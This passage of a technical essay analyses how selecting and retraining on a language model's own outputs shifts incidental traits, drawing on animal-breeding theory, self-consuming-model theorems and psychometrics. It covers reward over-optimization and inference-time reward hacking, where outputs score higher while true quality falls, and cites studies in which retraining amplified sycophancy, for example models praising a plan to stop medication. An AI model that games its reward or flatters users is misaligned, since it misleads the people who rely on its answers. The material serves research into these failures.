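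| 4 | 0.24 | 2.61 | 1.31 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 2.86 | 1.43 | 0.10 |

Selection on the score does not change the regression of the trait on the score, so the trait still rises by 0.5 on average for every unit the score rises. But the correlation between them falls as the spread of the score narrows.

An auditor who examined only the fifth round would find a correlation of 0.14 in the pool and 0.10 in the selected set, and a rise in the trait of about 0.12. The auditor might conclude that selection hardly affects the trait, but the trait has risen by 1.43 standard deviations over the five rounds, with more than 90% of that rise in the first four. The trait's spread would not look suspicious either, because it is still 87% of its starting value.

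The regression slope would be more informative than the correlation. It is still 0.5, and multiplying it by the total rise in the score gives the total rise in the trait. But a slope is hard to estimate over a narrow range of scores. After five rounds, the auditor would need about 35 times as many outputs as in the first pool to get the same precision.

Stricter selection raises the limit on the total gain only slightly, from 3.2 standard deviations for best-of-2 to 3.9 for best-of-16. *SN-EDA* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a similar loop in optimization algorithms that keep the best candidate solutions, fit a normal distribution to them and sample again. When the algorithm keeps the top 35%, the first round gains about as much as best-of-4 does, but only 29% of the variance remains, compared with 49% for best-of-4. The total gain therefore cannot exceed 2.28 standard deviations.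 To keep improving, the algorithm would have to multiply the variance by at least 3.47 after every round.

The limit also depends on refitting a symmetric curve. Zhang and colleagues point out that the selected solutions have a long tail toward better values, which a fitted normal distribution discards. When they sampled from a skewed distribution instead, the limit rose to 4.12. A model that reproduced the selected scores exactly would keep the whole tail. Five rounds of best-of-4 would then equal a single round of best-of-1,024, because each round after the first would choose among four outputs that had each already won the previous rounds. The score would rise by about 3.2 and the trait by 1.6, and their correlation would fall only to about 0.20. Each later round would add less, but the total would grow without limit.

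### What breeders have observed

Animal breeders have long dealt with both effects. They call a change in an unselected trait a correlated response. Ridenhour (2026), in *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation*, gives the standard equation for it:

change in average traits = G × selection gradient

The selection gradient measures how steeply the logarithm of average fitness rises with each trait. G is the matrix of the traits' genetic variances and covariances. Even if only one trait affects fitness, the others change in proportion to their genetic covariance with it. Ridenhour notes that the same mathematics describes search algorithms that sample from a normal distribution, with the covariances of the sampled solutions in place of G.

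Selecting for one trait can change correlated traits just as much. In *Eleven generations of selection for the duration of fertility*, an experiment on ducks, the selected trait rose by 103% of its initial average, and three related traits rose by between 79% and 116%. Two correlated traits had changed significantly by the fourth generation, another by the fifth, and one only by the eleventh.

Some correlated responses are harmful. According to *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production*, breeding for the most profitable production traits was associated with a decline in reproduction and welfare. *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* reports that rapid weight gain is associated with weak bones, tendons and ligaments, and that a heavier body puts more stress on the skeleton. Selection for growth can therefore produce lame birds even if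 no breeder intends it.

Selection also reduces variance in breeding, which breeders call the Bulmer effect. *Response to genomic selection* gives the fraction of variance lost among the selected parents as k = i(i − x), where x is the cut-off and i is the average of the selected animals, both in standard deviations from the mean. This k, the same as in the restriction formulas, is usually between 0.7 and 0.9 in breeding, compared with 0.51 for best-of-4.

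Yet animal populations lose variance much more slowly than the loop in the table, where 97% of the score's variance is gone after five rounds. In the simulations in *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, genetic variance fell by more than 20% in the first three generations. After 50 generations, less than 20% of the original variance remained under some selection methods, and about 40% remained when animals were selected on their own measured performance. In a real population of dairy sheep, Macedo, Christensen and Legarra (2020, *Selection and drift reduce genetic variation for milk yield*) found that genetic variance among females had fallen by about 13%. They attributed 10 percentage points to the Bulmer effect and 3 to genetic drift, the random change in a population of limited size.

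Reproduction restores much of the variance. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, so siblings differ even when their parents are almost equally good. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* gives an example with two genes, each with a favorable and an unfavorable version. The four combinations start out equally common, and their relative fitness is 1 − s with no favorable version, 1 with one, and 1 + s with two. Selection then creates a covariance of −s²/16 between the favorable versions, which is another case of Berkson's paradox. Because favorable versions now tend to occur with unfavorable ones, animals differ less in their total genetic value. Recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, breaks up these combinations. When researchers suppressed recombination in fruit flies in the 1970s, the flies responded less to long-term selection.

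Fine-tuning on selected outputs has no counterpart to genetic recombination. Random token sampling reproduces the variety the model has learned, but it doesn't restore variety that training has removed. A model can combine traits in ways its training texts did not, and a developer can add new prompts or raise the sampling temperature, but nothing guarantees new variation every round. *The effect of long-range linkage disequilibrium on allele-frequency dynamics under stabilizing selection* describes how variance settles at a level where selection creates associations between alleles as fast as recombination breaks them down. That result concerns selection for intermediate values, but whatever the selection favors, a fine-tuning loop lacks the recombination needed for this balance.

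A population that loses variance too quickly can stop before it reaches a fitness peak. Ridenhour proves that the population's average will reach a nearby peak if no step is too large and the variance in whichever direction it is smallest sums to infinity over the generations. In the best-of-4 loop, the variance of the score sums to only about 2, so this guarantee does not apply.

Repeated selection can also strengthen trade-offs between traits. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* recounts Falconer's 1960 point that when animals are selected on an index combining several traits, gene versions that improve two traits at once spread first. Once every animal has them, the remaining differences come from genes that help one trait and harm the other. In one scenario simulated in *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures*, the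 correlation between milk production and fertility fell from about 0.65 to 0.34 over 50 generations, even though every gene affected both traits in the same direction.

The corresponding change is much faster in the best-of-4 loop. If correctness and polish start out independent and the score is their sum, their correlation is −0.34 after one round, −0.61 after two and −0.94 after five. After five rounds, almost all outputs have nearly the same total score, so a more polished output is nearly always less correct. Average correctness and average polish have still both risen by about 2 standard deviations.

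### Theorems about retraining on chosen outputs

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved where a loop of this kind ends. In their setting, a model generates K candidates and a user picks one, with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the candidate's reward. The next model learns the distribution of the chosen outputs perfectly, and the cycle repeats. If the reward has a highest value r*, then in each round

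increase in average e^r ≥ (K − 1)/K × variance of e^r / e^(r*)

The average reward keeps rising as long as outputs differ in reward. In the limit, only outputs with the highest reward remain, so the variance of the reward is zero.

Ferbach and colleagues showed that if the starting model gives the highest-reward outputs nonzero probability, the loop converges to the starting model's distribution restricted to those outputs. An incidental trait therefore ends up exactly as common as it was among the starting model's highest-reward outputs. In the flattery example with a pass/fail reward, that is again 14.3%, however many rounds the developer runs.

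With many candidates, one round multiplies each output's probability by e^r, where r is the output's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds, the multiplier is e^(tr). Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback would ideally give the same result with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the starting model. Ten rounds of selection and retraining are therefore equivalent to one optimization with a penalty of strength 1/10.

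This gradual form of selection can preserve variation. If the reward follows a bell curve with no upper limit, weighting outputs by e^r raises the average reward but leaves its spread unchanged. A trait correlated 0.5 with the reward would still be correlated 0.5 after five rounds, so the late audit that failed for best-of-4 would detect it. How quickly the correlation fades depends on the selection rule as well as the number of rounds.

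Ferbach and colleagues illustrated their results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as airplanes and frogs. In one experiment, the reward was a classifier's confidence in whatever class it named. This reward incidentally favored some classes because the classifier was more confident about them, and the classes became increasingly unequal over repeated rounds. When chosen images made up only a third of the training data and real images the rest, the classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward still rose before leveling off.

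### Preferences that change with the model

The 2024 theorem assumes users always want the same things. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let users' preferences drift toward whatever the current model produces. They represent each output as a list of features and the users' preference as a direction in the same feature space. The reward is higher when the two align more closely. After every round, the preference moves part of the way toward the new model's average features.

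When all the training data come from chosen outputs, any output can take over if it starts with a large enough share of the model's distribution and users' preferences start close enough to its features. Its share then approaches 100%, and the preferences settle on it. The proof requires each output to have distinct features, because users cannot choose between two outputs that look the same to them.

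Developers can prevent this by mixing reference data, a fixed dataset such as real images or stored outputs of the original model, into every round. Wei and colleagues prove that if the share of chosen outputs is small enough, the model and the preferences converge to the same outcome from any starting point. The threshold depends on τ, which measures how consistently users pick the better-aligned option. Their proof requires chosen outputs to make up less than 0.3% of the data when τ = 1, and less than one part in ten billion when τ = 5, the value in their main experiments. The theorem therefore shows that a safe share exists but gives no useful estimate of its size.

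When users initially preferred airplanes, an image model trained only on its chosen outputs went from producing about 10% airplanes to more than 95% in 20 rounds, and it converged on cats when users initially preferred cats. When real images made up 90% of each round's training data, the classes stayed near their original shares with either preference. With equal parts of real and chosen images, airplanes leveled off at around half. Preferences changed slowly, and Wei and colleagues attribute the differences to the mix of data, so these experiments are closer to a test of fixed preferences than of changing ones.

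GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, behaved similarly with news articles. When trained only on its chosen outputs, it produced more than 90% sports articles by the tenth round. Both theorems assume that the model learns the training distribution exactly, but GPT-2 clearly did not. World news made up only about 12% of its output even when 90% of the training data came from a reference set that was one-quarter world news.

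In the flattery example, the final share of flattery depends strongly on how much of each round's data consists of selected outputs. Suppose the pass rates stay at 60% and 40%, and the reference data keep the original 10% flattery. If selected outputs make up half of the data, flattery levels off at about 16%. If they make up 80%, it levels off at 50%, and at 90% it reaches 74%. Without reference data, flattery would approach 100%. When flattery is rare, selection multiplies its share by nearly 1.5, so the rise is modest unless selected outputs make up more than about two-thirds of the data.

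Ferbach and colleagues proved a more general bound on divergence from the reference distribution, for choices among K candidates. It applies when chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the data and the loop starts from the reference distribution. If K is 4 and chosen outputs are a sixth of the data, the divergence cannot exceed 0.92 nats. The same reasoning implies that no trait can become more than 2.5 times as common as it was in the reference distribution.

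Reference data cannot correct the direction of selection. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a platform where some of the people choosing outputs are trying to sabotage it. The paper's bounds on the change in users' average reward depend on the covariance between what users want and what the saboteurs choose. If that covariance is negative, the model is no longer guaranteed to serve users better than the original data, even with reference data mixed in. The result gives only a lower bound, so it doesn't prove that the model will get worse.

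### Retraining without selection

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually do not amplify their own traits when they train on their own outputs. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. If models amplified their traits whenever they trained this way, these theorems would describe only one part of a larger problem.

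Roe and colleagues first trained models to show one of seven traits: sycophancy, misalignment, hopelessness, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive style, or pessimism about Nvidia's stock. Each model then generated training data for the next. In the main experiment, every new model started from the original one, so only the data carried the trait forward. The researchers used chat models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families with 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, and models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters for free-form documents. Another language model rated how strongly answers to 12 prompts showed each trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if the rating had risen by at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later.

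Most traits stayed level or faded, and only 12 of 270 document runs showed amplification. With enough data, the mystical style persisted for 20 cycles without growing stronger. Where amplification occurred, small changes often removed it. For example, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but fell almost to zero with 26.

Hopelessness and sycophancy were partial exceptions among the chat models. Hopeless models usually ended up repeating apologies or complaints, but sycophantic ones stayed fluent while praising plans such as stopping medication. The researchers repeated the runs that had amplified a trait, keeping the first model but changing the random seeds used after it. Hopelessness grew again in 36 of 60 runs and sycophancy in 5 of 40. Across all traits, amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs. When the researchers also retrained the first model,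 amplification recurred in only 1 of 170, partly because the new first model often failed to acquire the trait.

The more consistent exception involved direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Roe and colleagues always labeled the latest model's answer as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and they trained the same model further in each cycle. Superstitious optimism and the mystical style grew strongly across a wide range of settings, contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew. Amplification mostly disappeared when each cycle started again from the original model.

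A difference in selection may reconcile these findings with the theorems. In the chat and document loops, the researchers trained on the outputs without ranking or filtering them, so selection could not move the average. Imperfect copying and restarting from the original model would then tend to weaken the trait. The DPO loop did use selection, because it marked the latest model's answers as preferred. This favors any trait that the latest model shows more than the original did.

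Chance could account for some of the remaining amplification. Suppose 40% of a model's answers show a trait, and each cycle trains on 30 of them. Even with perfect copying, random sampling would typically move the share by about 9 percentage points in one cycle and 19 over five. With 1,000 answers per cycle, the typical change over five cycles would be only 3.5 points. This effect, equivalent to genetic drift, fits the finding that amplification appeared mainly with small samples, while larger ones kept traits steady. But hopelessness recurred too often for drift to be a convincing explanation, and some of the runs where it recurred continued from the previous model without any selector.

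The results could also differ because the theorems assume perfect learning, whereas Roe and colleagues trained on small datasets with LoRA. They also cite an earlier study in which GPT-2's political bias grew as it trained repeatedly on its own articles, so amplification may not always require a selector. None of Roe and colleagues' loops chose among answers by an ordinary quality score. Repeating their chat experiment with best-of-4 selection, alongside a control that picks one of the four at random, would test whether the missing selector explains the difference.

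## What happens when the score is an imperfect measure of quality

A reward model's validity is the correlation between its scores and the true quality of the outputs, which in practice usually means the ratings of careful human judges. For answers to a single prompt, the score has three parts:

score = quality + preference for other traits + noise

The preference is what the reward model consistently adds to the score for traits that don't make an answer better. The best-known such trait is length. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), people tend to prefer longer answers, and reward models can learn this bias. Noise is the remaining error, which follows no pattern. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a similar split into a true and a spurious component.

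When a score is the sum of an answer's quality, a bonus for length and random error, choosing the highest-scoring of n answers (best-of-n) raises all three on average, because each contributes to a high score. If the three parts are independent and follow bell curves, each one's average share of the rise in the score equals its share of the score's variance.

### A reward model with a validity of 0.6

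Suppose that, with every quantity in standard deviations of the pool,

score = 0.6 × quality + 0.5 × length + 0.62 × noise

The squares of the three numbers add up to 1, so the score also has a standard deviation of 1, and its correlation with quality is 0.6. Length is unrelated to quality in the pool.

| n | Rise in score | Rise in quality | Rise in length | Part of the score's rise due to noise | Validity among winners |
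|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 1.17 | 0.91 | 0.32 |

With best-of-16, the score rises by 1.77 standard deviations and quality by 1.06. Selecting with a perfect measure of quality would have raised quality by 1.77. Answers also become 0.88 standard deviations longer, which brings no benefit.

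The unwanted trait could also be confidence. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) considers a score that, among acceptable answers, never falls as stated confidence rises. Best-of-n then worsens the model's calibration, the match between its stated confidence and its accuracy. This happens even if the score contains no noise, so a more precise reward model would not prevent it.

### The winner's curse

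In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that best-of-n has the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. In the example, 0.69 of the 1.77 rise in the score is noise that happened to favor the winners. If the developer scores the winning answers again with fresh noise, their average falls to 1.08, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

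Scoring again removes only the errors that differ between the two scorings. A language-model judge that samples its verdicts may grade the same answer differently the second time. A reward model normally gives identical text an identical score, so the developer would need a second reward model with different errors. Neither approach would expose a preference for longer answers that both scorings share. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that combining several reward models reduces the exploitation of their errors but does not eliminate it, possibly because the models share some errors.

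The source of the noise also affects training. A judge's random errors do not depend on the text, so a model cannot learn them. Even a model that reproduced the selected answers perfectly would score 1.08 when the judge graded its outputs again, and a developer expecting 1.77 might wrongly conclude that training had failed. With a fixed reward model, the fine-tuned model can learn the wording that triggers scoring errors, which keeps its score high without a corresponding gain in quality.

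Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflates scores when models improve their own instructions. Qwen models repeatedly wrote four new versions of an instruction, scored them on a set of questions small enough to make the scores noisy, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. After up to 20 rounds, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the 16 questions used for selection than on 600 unused questions. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

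Some reported gains reflected no real improvement. In loops that began with a competent instruction and used 16 questions, scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while accuracy on unused questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. These loops selected instructions rather than training data, but the same statistics apply. Hu and Tang's formula for the overstatement multiplies the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate by the fraction of the score's variance that is noise. In the best-of-16 example, this gives 1.77 × 0.39, or 0.69.

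### A fall in validity that is not a failure

As n grows in the table, quality keeps rising, but the validity measured among the winners keeps falling, even though the reward model is unchanged. Validity falls because the winners' scores vary less. For best-of-16, the u ratio is 0.54, and a correlation of 0.60 falls to 0.38 under the formula for direct restriction.

This is the closest parallel between language models and the admissions test, because best-of-n selects on the same score whose validity is in question. The reward model picks the better of two random answers to a prompt about 70% of the time when both come from the pool, but only about 62% of the time when both are winners of separate best-of-n runs. Part of any apparent breakdown of a reward model on optimized outputs is therefore a statistical artifact.

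The artifact can also lead a developer to replace a good reward model with a worse one, for the same reason that the weaker predictor looked better in Dunbar and Linn's calculation. Suppose a rival model has a validity of 0.5 in the pool, and its scores correlate with the current model's only because both correlate with quality. Among the current model's best-of-16 winners, the rival's validity is 0.45 and the current model's is 0.38. Testing both on a random sample from the pool would rank them correctly.

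The slope of the regression of quality on score is a better check than the correlation among the winners, because selection leaves the slope at 0.6. If people rate the best-of-16 winners about 1.06 standard deviations above the pool average, the reward model is working as well as its validity of 0.6 implies, even if the correlation among the winners is low. A much smaller gain would suggest that score and quality are related differently at the top of the scale.

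### When quality falls as n grows

Lambert describes reward over-optimization as the reward model's score continuing to improve while actual quality eventually gets worse. Range restriction cannot cause this, since it affects the correlation between score and quality, not the average quality of the selected outputs.

For a given prompt, best-of-n doesn't change the average quality of answers at each score, so if quality falls as n grows, the highest-scoring answers in the pool were already worse than some lower-scoring ones. A developer could easily miss this in a random check of 200 answers, which would include only about ten from the top 5% of scores. With n = 64, the selected answer comes from that top 5% 96% of the time.

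Khalaf and colleagues work out the consequences. They rank every possible answer by its score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let q(x) be the average true quality at rank x. The average quality of a best-of-n answer is then

∫ q(x) × n xⁿ⁻¹ dx, with x running from 0 to 1

As n grows, the weight n xⁿ⁻¹ shifts toward the highest scores. If q rises with the score and then falls, average quality under best-of-n either rises with n and then falls, or falls from the first extra sample. Khalaf and colleagues call the n at which average quality peaks the hacking threshold. They state their theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general, because average quality can rise and fall several times as n grows if q has several peaks.

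In the toy case, quality is highest at about the 92nd percentile of the score and falls to zero at the very top. Average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.19 for a single sample. It rises to 0.68 when the highest-scoring of n = 12 samples is kept and falls back to 0.19 at n = 156, while the score keeps rising.

A reward model's overall validity is a poor guide to whether this will happen. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared scores with errors in different parts of the ranking and showed that, in reinforcement learning, errors among the best outputs do by far the most damage. The table shows two of these error patterns applied to best-of-n. One score ranks the bottom 90% of answers correctly but reverses the order of the top 10%, while the other ranks the top 10% correctly but reverses the order of the rest. The last three columns give the true win rate against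 a single random answer.

| Score | Rank correlation with quality in the pool | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% reversed | 0.998 | 79.8% | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| Bottom 90% reversed | −0.46 | 44.6% | 79.4% | 98.4% |

By n = 64, the answers picked by the score that correlates nearly perfectly with quality in the pool have begun to get worse, and those picked by the negatively correlated score are now better. A correlation measured on random outputs mostly reflects answers that best-of-64 will almost never select.

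*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about choosing treatments. It constructs a predictive model that is based on data from randomized assignment, is evaluated on separate data, and has a small average error. The treatment the model ranks highest still delivers none of the predicted benefit, because the error is concentrated where data are sparse. Fresh data cannot correct such an error if they are equally sparse there.

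### Why wrong answers can win

For problems with a definite right answer, best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show that these two maxima can grow at different rates. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers follow separate bell curves, with averages μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, accuracy first rises and eventually falls toward zero. The wrong answers' maximum catches up at roughly

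n* = exp[ (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ]

n* is very sensitive to the difference in spread. If the averages are one unit apart and σc is 1, n* is about 7 when σw is 1.5, about 260 when σw is 1.3, and about 270,000 when σw is 1.2. The formula is approximate and ignores how common correct answers are, but it shows that a larger spread among wrong answers may not matter at any n a developer would use.

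Yano and colleagues tested six recent reward models on 2,878 pairings of a math or programming problem with a language model, using 10,000 sampled answers for each pairing. Correct answers scored higher on average, but for most of the reward models, the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As the number of samples grew, accuracy peaked and then declined in some settings, and kept improving or leveled off in others. Even where accuracy improved, it often fell further behind what a perfect selector would have achieved with the same samples.

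Even errors in the score that are unrelated to quality can cancel the benefit of selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If extreme errors are very rare, as with a bell curve, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. If they are much more common than that (a heavy-tailed distribution), a model can reach an arbitrarily high score while being no better than the starting model.

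The reason is similar for best-of-n. When errors in the score follow a bell curve, a very high score usually reflects both high quality and a favorable error. When the errors are heavy-tailed and quality follows a bell curve, a very high score is more likely to come from an enormous error alone, so the top-scoring of a very large number of samples is about as good as a random one. Quality falls back to its starting level but not below it, unlike in Yano and colleagues' case. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

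A pass/fail checker doesn't produce a decline, because it cannot rank one passing answer above another. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, α the share of wrong answers that pass, and β the share of correct answers that fail. The overall pass rate is q = (1 − p)α + p(1 − β). *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) derives the accuracy of best-of-n, choosing at random among ties:

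accuracy = [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] × p(1 − β)/q + (1 − q)ⁿ × pβ/(1 − q)

The first term covers runs in which at least one sample passes, and the second covers runs in which none does. If 30% of answers are correct and the checker rejects 10% of correct answers and passes 10% of incorrect ones, accuracy is 30% with one sample, 65% with four and 79% with sixteen. It then levels off at 79.4%, the share of passing answers that are correct.

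That ceiling is much lower on hard prompts. If only 2% of answers are correct, the same checker passes so many wrong ones that only 15.5% of the answers it passes are correct. A developer who gives the model harder questions in each round of expert iteration may therefore train it on mostly wrong answers, even if the checker's error rates stay the same.

### Experiments with imitation reward models

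Experimenters usually study over-optimization by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They train a smaller reward model on preference labels from the larger one, select outputs with the smaller model, and treat the larger model's score as the true measure of quality.

Khalaf and colleagues did this with 800 prompts and 12,600 answers per prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They trained reward models with 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and in half the conditions they corrupted 25% of the labels at random. True quality often rose and then fell as n increased. This happened even with clean labels, but was more pronounced with corrupted labels and with fewer comparisons. In some runs quality declined from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all. In a few runs quality fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n, as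 in the table's second row.

These reward models were tiny, so the experiment shows what can go wrong but not how often current reward models fail. The larger model's score is also an imperfect measure of quality. If both reward models favor long answers, added length looks like a real improvement in the experiment.

In a more controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues sampled 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and built a score that was correct except among the top 5% to 20% of summaries, where better summaries scored lower. Quality again peaked and then fell as n increased. This confirms the arithmetic, but only for an error the researchers introduced deliberately.

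### The conditions for optimality

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate only when n is well chosen and the reward model rarely disagrees with true quality, so the theorem does not contradict these results. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as common. If the reward model and true quality disagree about the better answer in 1% of random pairs from the pool, they can therefore disagree in at most 16% of comparisons under best-of-16. Increasing n makes excellent answers easier to find but raises this limit, and the best n balances the two effects.

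In the earlier example with a validity of 0.6, ε is about 30%. The limit on errors exceeds 100% at n = 4, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee, even though quality rises at every n. The theorem allows for the worst possible placement of errors, but the bell-curve errors in this example are spread evenly. A developer who knows only the overall error rate cannot tell which case applies.

An earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues (2025) found best-of-n suboptimal, but it measured expected reward rather than win rate. A few rare answers with very high true reward can dominate expected reward, while each counts as only one win in a win rate. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal on both.

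The paper also proves that the decline at large n disappears if the developer picks at random from a fixed top fraction of the samples, such as the highest-scoring quarter, instead of always taking the highest. Drawing more samples then gives a more precise estimate of the cut-off without moving selection further into the tail. The paper reports no experiments, and the developer still needs some ratings of true quality to choose the fraction or n well. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the hacking threshold also requires such ratings.

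### Retraining the reward model on the winners

Developers often respond to over-optimization by collecting new human ratings and retraining the reward model. If they collect ratings only for outputs that passed earlier selection, the new reward model learns from a restricted sample.

In the example with a validity of 0.6, length and quality are unrelated in the pool but have a correlation of −0.27 among best-of-16 winners because of Berkson's paradox. Unless the new reward model can detect quality directly, it will tend to learn that long answers are bad. If the developer then uses it to rank a fresh pool, it will replace the original bias toward long answers with a bias toward short ones, even though length is unrelated to quality there.

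The same ratings could also help correct the old score. Among answers with equal scores, longer ones are worse on average, both in the pool and among the winners. The best linear prediction of quality is 0.8 × score − 0.4 × length, which has a validity of 0.69, compared with 0.6 for the score alone. A developer could estimate this formula without bias from the winners alone, because it includes the variable used for selection. However, the winners' scores vary so little that estimating how quality rises with the score would take about 3.4 times as many ratings as it would in a random sample to be as precise.

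If a checker keeps only correct answers, a reward model trained on them can't learn to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, because the training data has no wrong answers. The model might still rank the kept answers well by style, and then give high scores to well-written wrong answers in a new pool.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested several ways of retraining over four rounds. In each round, the researchers sampled pairs of answers from the latest language model and labeled them with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They then trained a much smaller reward model on those labels and optimized the language model against it. Over-optimization shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains tapered off after three rounds.

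Wolf and colleagues found that training each reward model on the comparisons from every round so far worked much better than the alternatives, including using only the latest comparisons. This fits the argument for keeping a wide range of outputs, but the combined dataset was also larger. When they drew equal samples from each round to keep the total size constant, and continued training the previous language model, they got the worst results. The amount of data may matter as much as its range. They also didn't filter the answers before labeling them, so their latest-round data were less restricted than a set of best-of-n winners would be.

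High-scoring outputs still have to be in the training data because errors among them do the most harm. A model's ordinary samples contain few of them, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward model trained naively on a stronger model's answers may learn superficial features of that model's writing. They instead had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of excellent answers from other models and turn the differences into explicit grading criteria. On general prompts, a model trained with the refined criteria won 39.7% of comparisons against a stronger model, up from 31.3% with criteria written from the prompt alone. On medical prompts, the figure rose from 21.7% to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so any bias in its judgments could have affected both the criteria and the results.

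## Psychometric corrections and whether they carry over to model outputs

If selection shrinks a correlation by a known amount, an analyst can work back to the original correlation. Suppose a reward model's scores correlate at 0.33 with human ratings among the answers it selected, and the standard deviation of those scores is 0.60 times that of the whole pool. The correlation across the pool should then be about 0.50. Psychologists have made such corrections since Karl Pearson published formulas for them in 1903, and several are still known by the case numbers Robert Thorndike gave them in 1949. The methods differ mainly in what the analyst must know about the unselected group.

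### When the selection variable is known

Thorndike's Case II is for direct restriction, where selection used one of the two variables being correlated. It solves the direct formula given earlier for the pool correlation:

ρ = r / √(r² + u²(1 − r²))

In the example, r² is 0.109 and u²(1 − r²) is 0.36 × 0.891, or 0.321. Dividing 0.33 by the square root of their sum, 0.655, gives a corrected correlation of 0.50. Johnson, Deary and Bouchard (2017), in *Have standard formulas correcting correlations for range restriction been adequately tested?*, point out that researchers often simplify the formula to r/u, which would give 0.55 here.

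Case II uses only the correlation in the selected set and the u ratio of the score. It assumes that only the score affected selection. Like the formula it reverses, it also assumes linearity and equal variance, and these must hold among the rejected outputs, which the analyst may never have seen.

Case II is most naturally used to estimate a reward model's validity from answers it selected. Both r and u should describe answers to the same prompt, but best-of-n keeps only one answer per prompt, so the analyst would need several selected answers for each. Case II doesn't work for a pass/fail checker because every selected answer has the same verdict, so u is 0 and there is no correlation to correct.

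Case III is for indirect restriction, where selection used a third variable. Let r be the correlation between two traits in the selected set, let a′ and b′ be their correlations with the score there, and let K = 1/u² − 1, where u is the score's u ratio. Then

ρ = (r + a′b′K) / √((1 + a′²K)(1 + b′²K))

In an earlier example, correctness and polish were uncorrelated in the pool but had a correlation of −0.47 after the developer kept the half of the answers with the highest sum of the two. Among the kept answers, each trait has a correlation of 0.52 with the sum, and K is 1.75. The product a′b′K is 0.47, which cancels the −0.47, so the corrected correlation is 0, as it was in the pool.

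The analyst needs the score of every selected output and the standard deviation of scores in the pool. As long as someone saved the reward model's scores, the analyst doesn't need to know how much correctness and polish each contribute to them.

Choosing the wrong case can make a correction almost useless. In the simulation by Sackett and colleagues where selection on A + B reduced a correlation from 0.50 to 0.05, Case II raised it only to 0.07, while the proper indirect correction restored it to 0.50. For the Belgian students, Case II would have given 0.16 instead of 0.46. With separate cut-offs on A and then B, however, Case II gave 0.48, close to the true value. The mistake is therefore most serious when one score combines the traits under study, as a reward model's score usually does.

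The multivariate correction, which Pearson began and D. N. Lawley generalized in 1943, allows for selection on several variables at once. It starts with B, the matrix of regression coefficients that predict the other traits from the selection variables, estimated in the selected set. If S and Σ are the covariance matrices of the selection variables in the selected set and the pool, then

pool covariances of the other traits = selected covariances + B(Σ − S)Bᵀ

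The covariances between the other traits and the selection variables become BΣ. *Predictive validity of admission tests and educational attainment on preclinical academic performance* applies this method to medical students admitted on both school grades and test scores. A developer who filtered outputs on graded scores for accuracy and readability could also use it. If the accuracy filter is pass/fail, accuracy doesn't vary in the selected set, so the analyst cannot estimate its column of B. The method can then recover correlations among the pool's correct answers, but not across the whole pool.

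### When nobody recorded the selection variable

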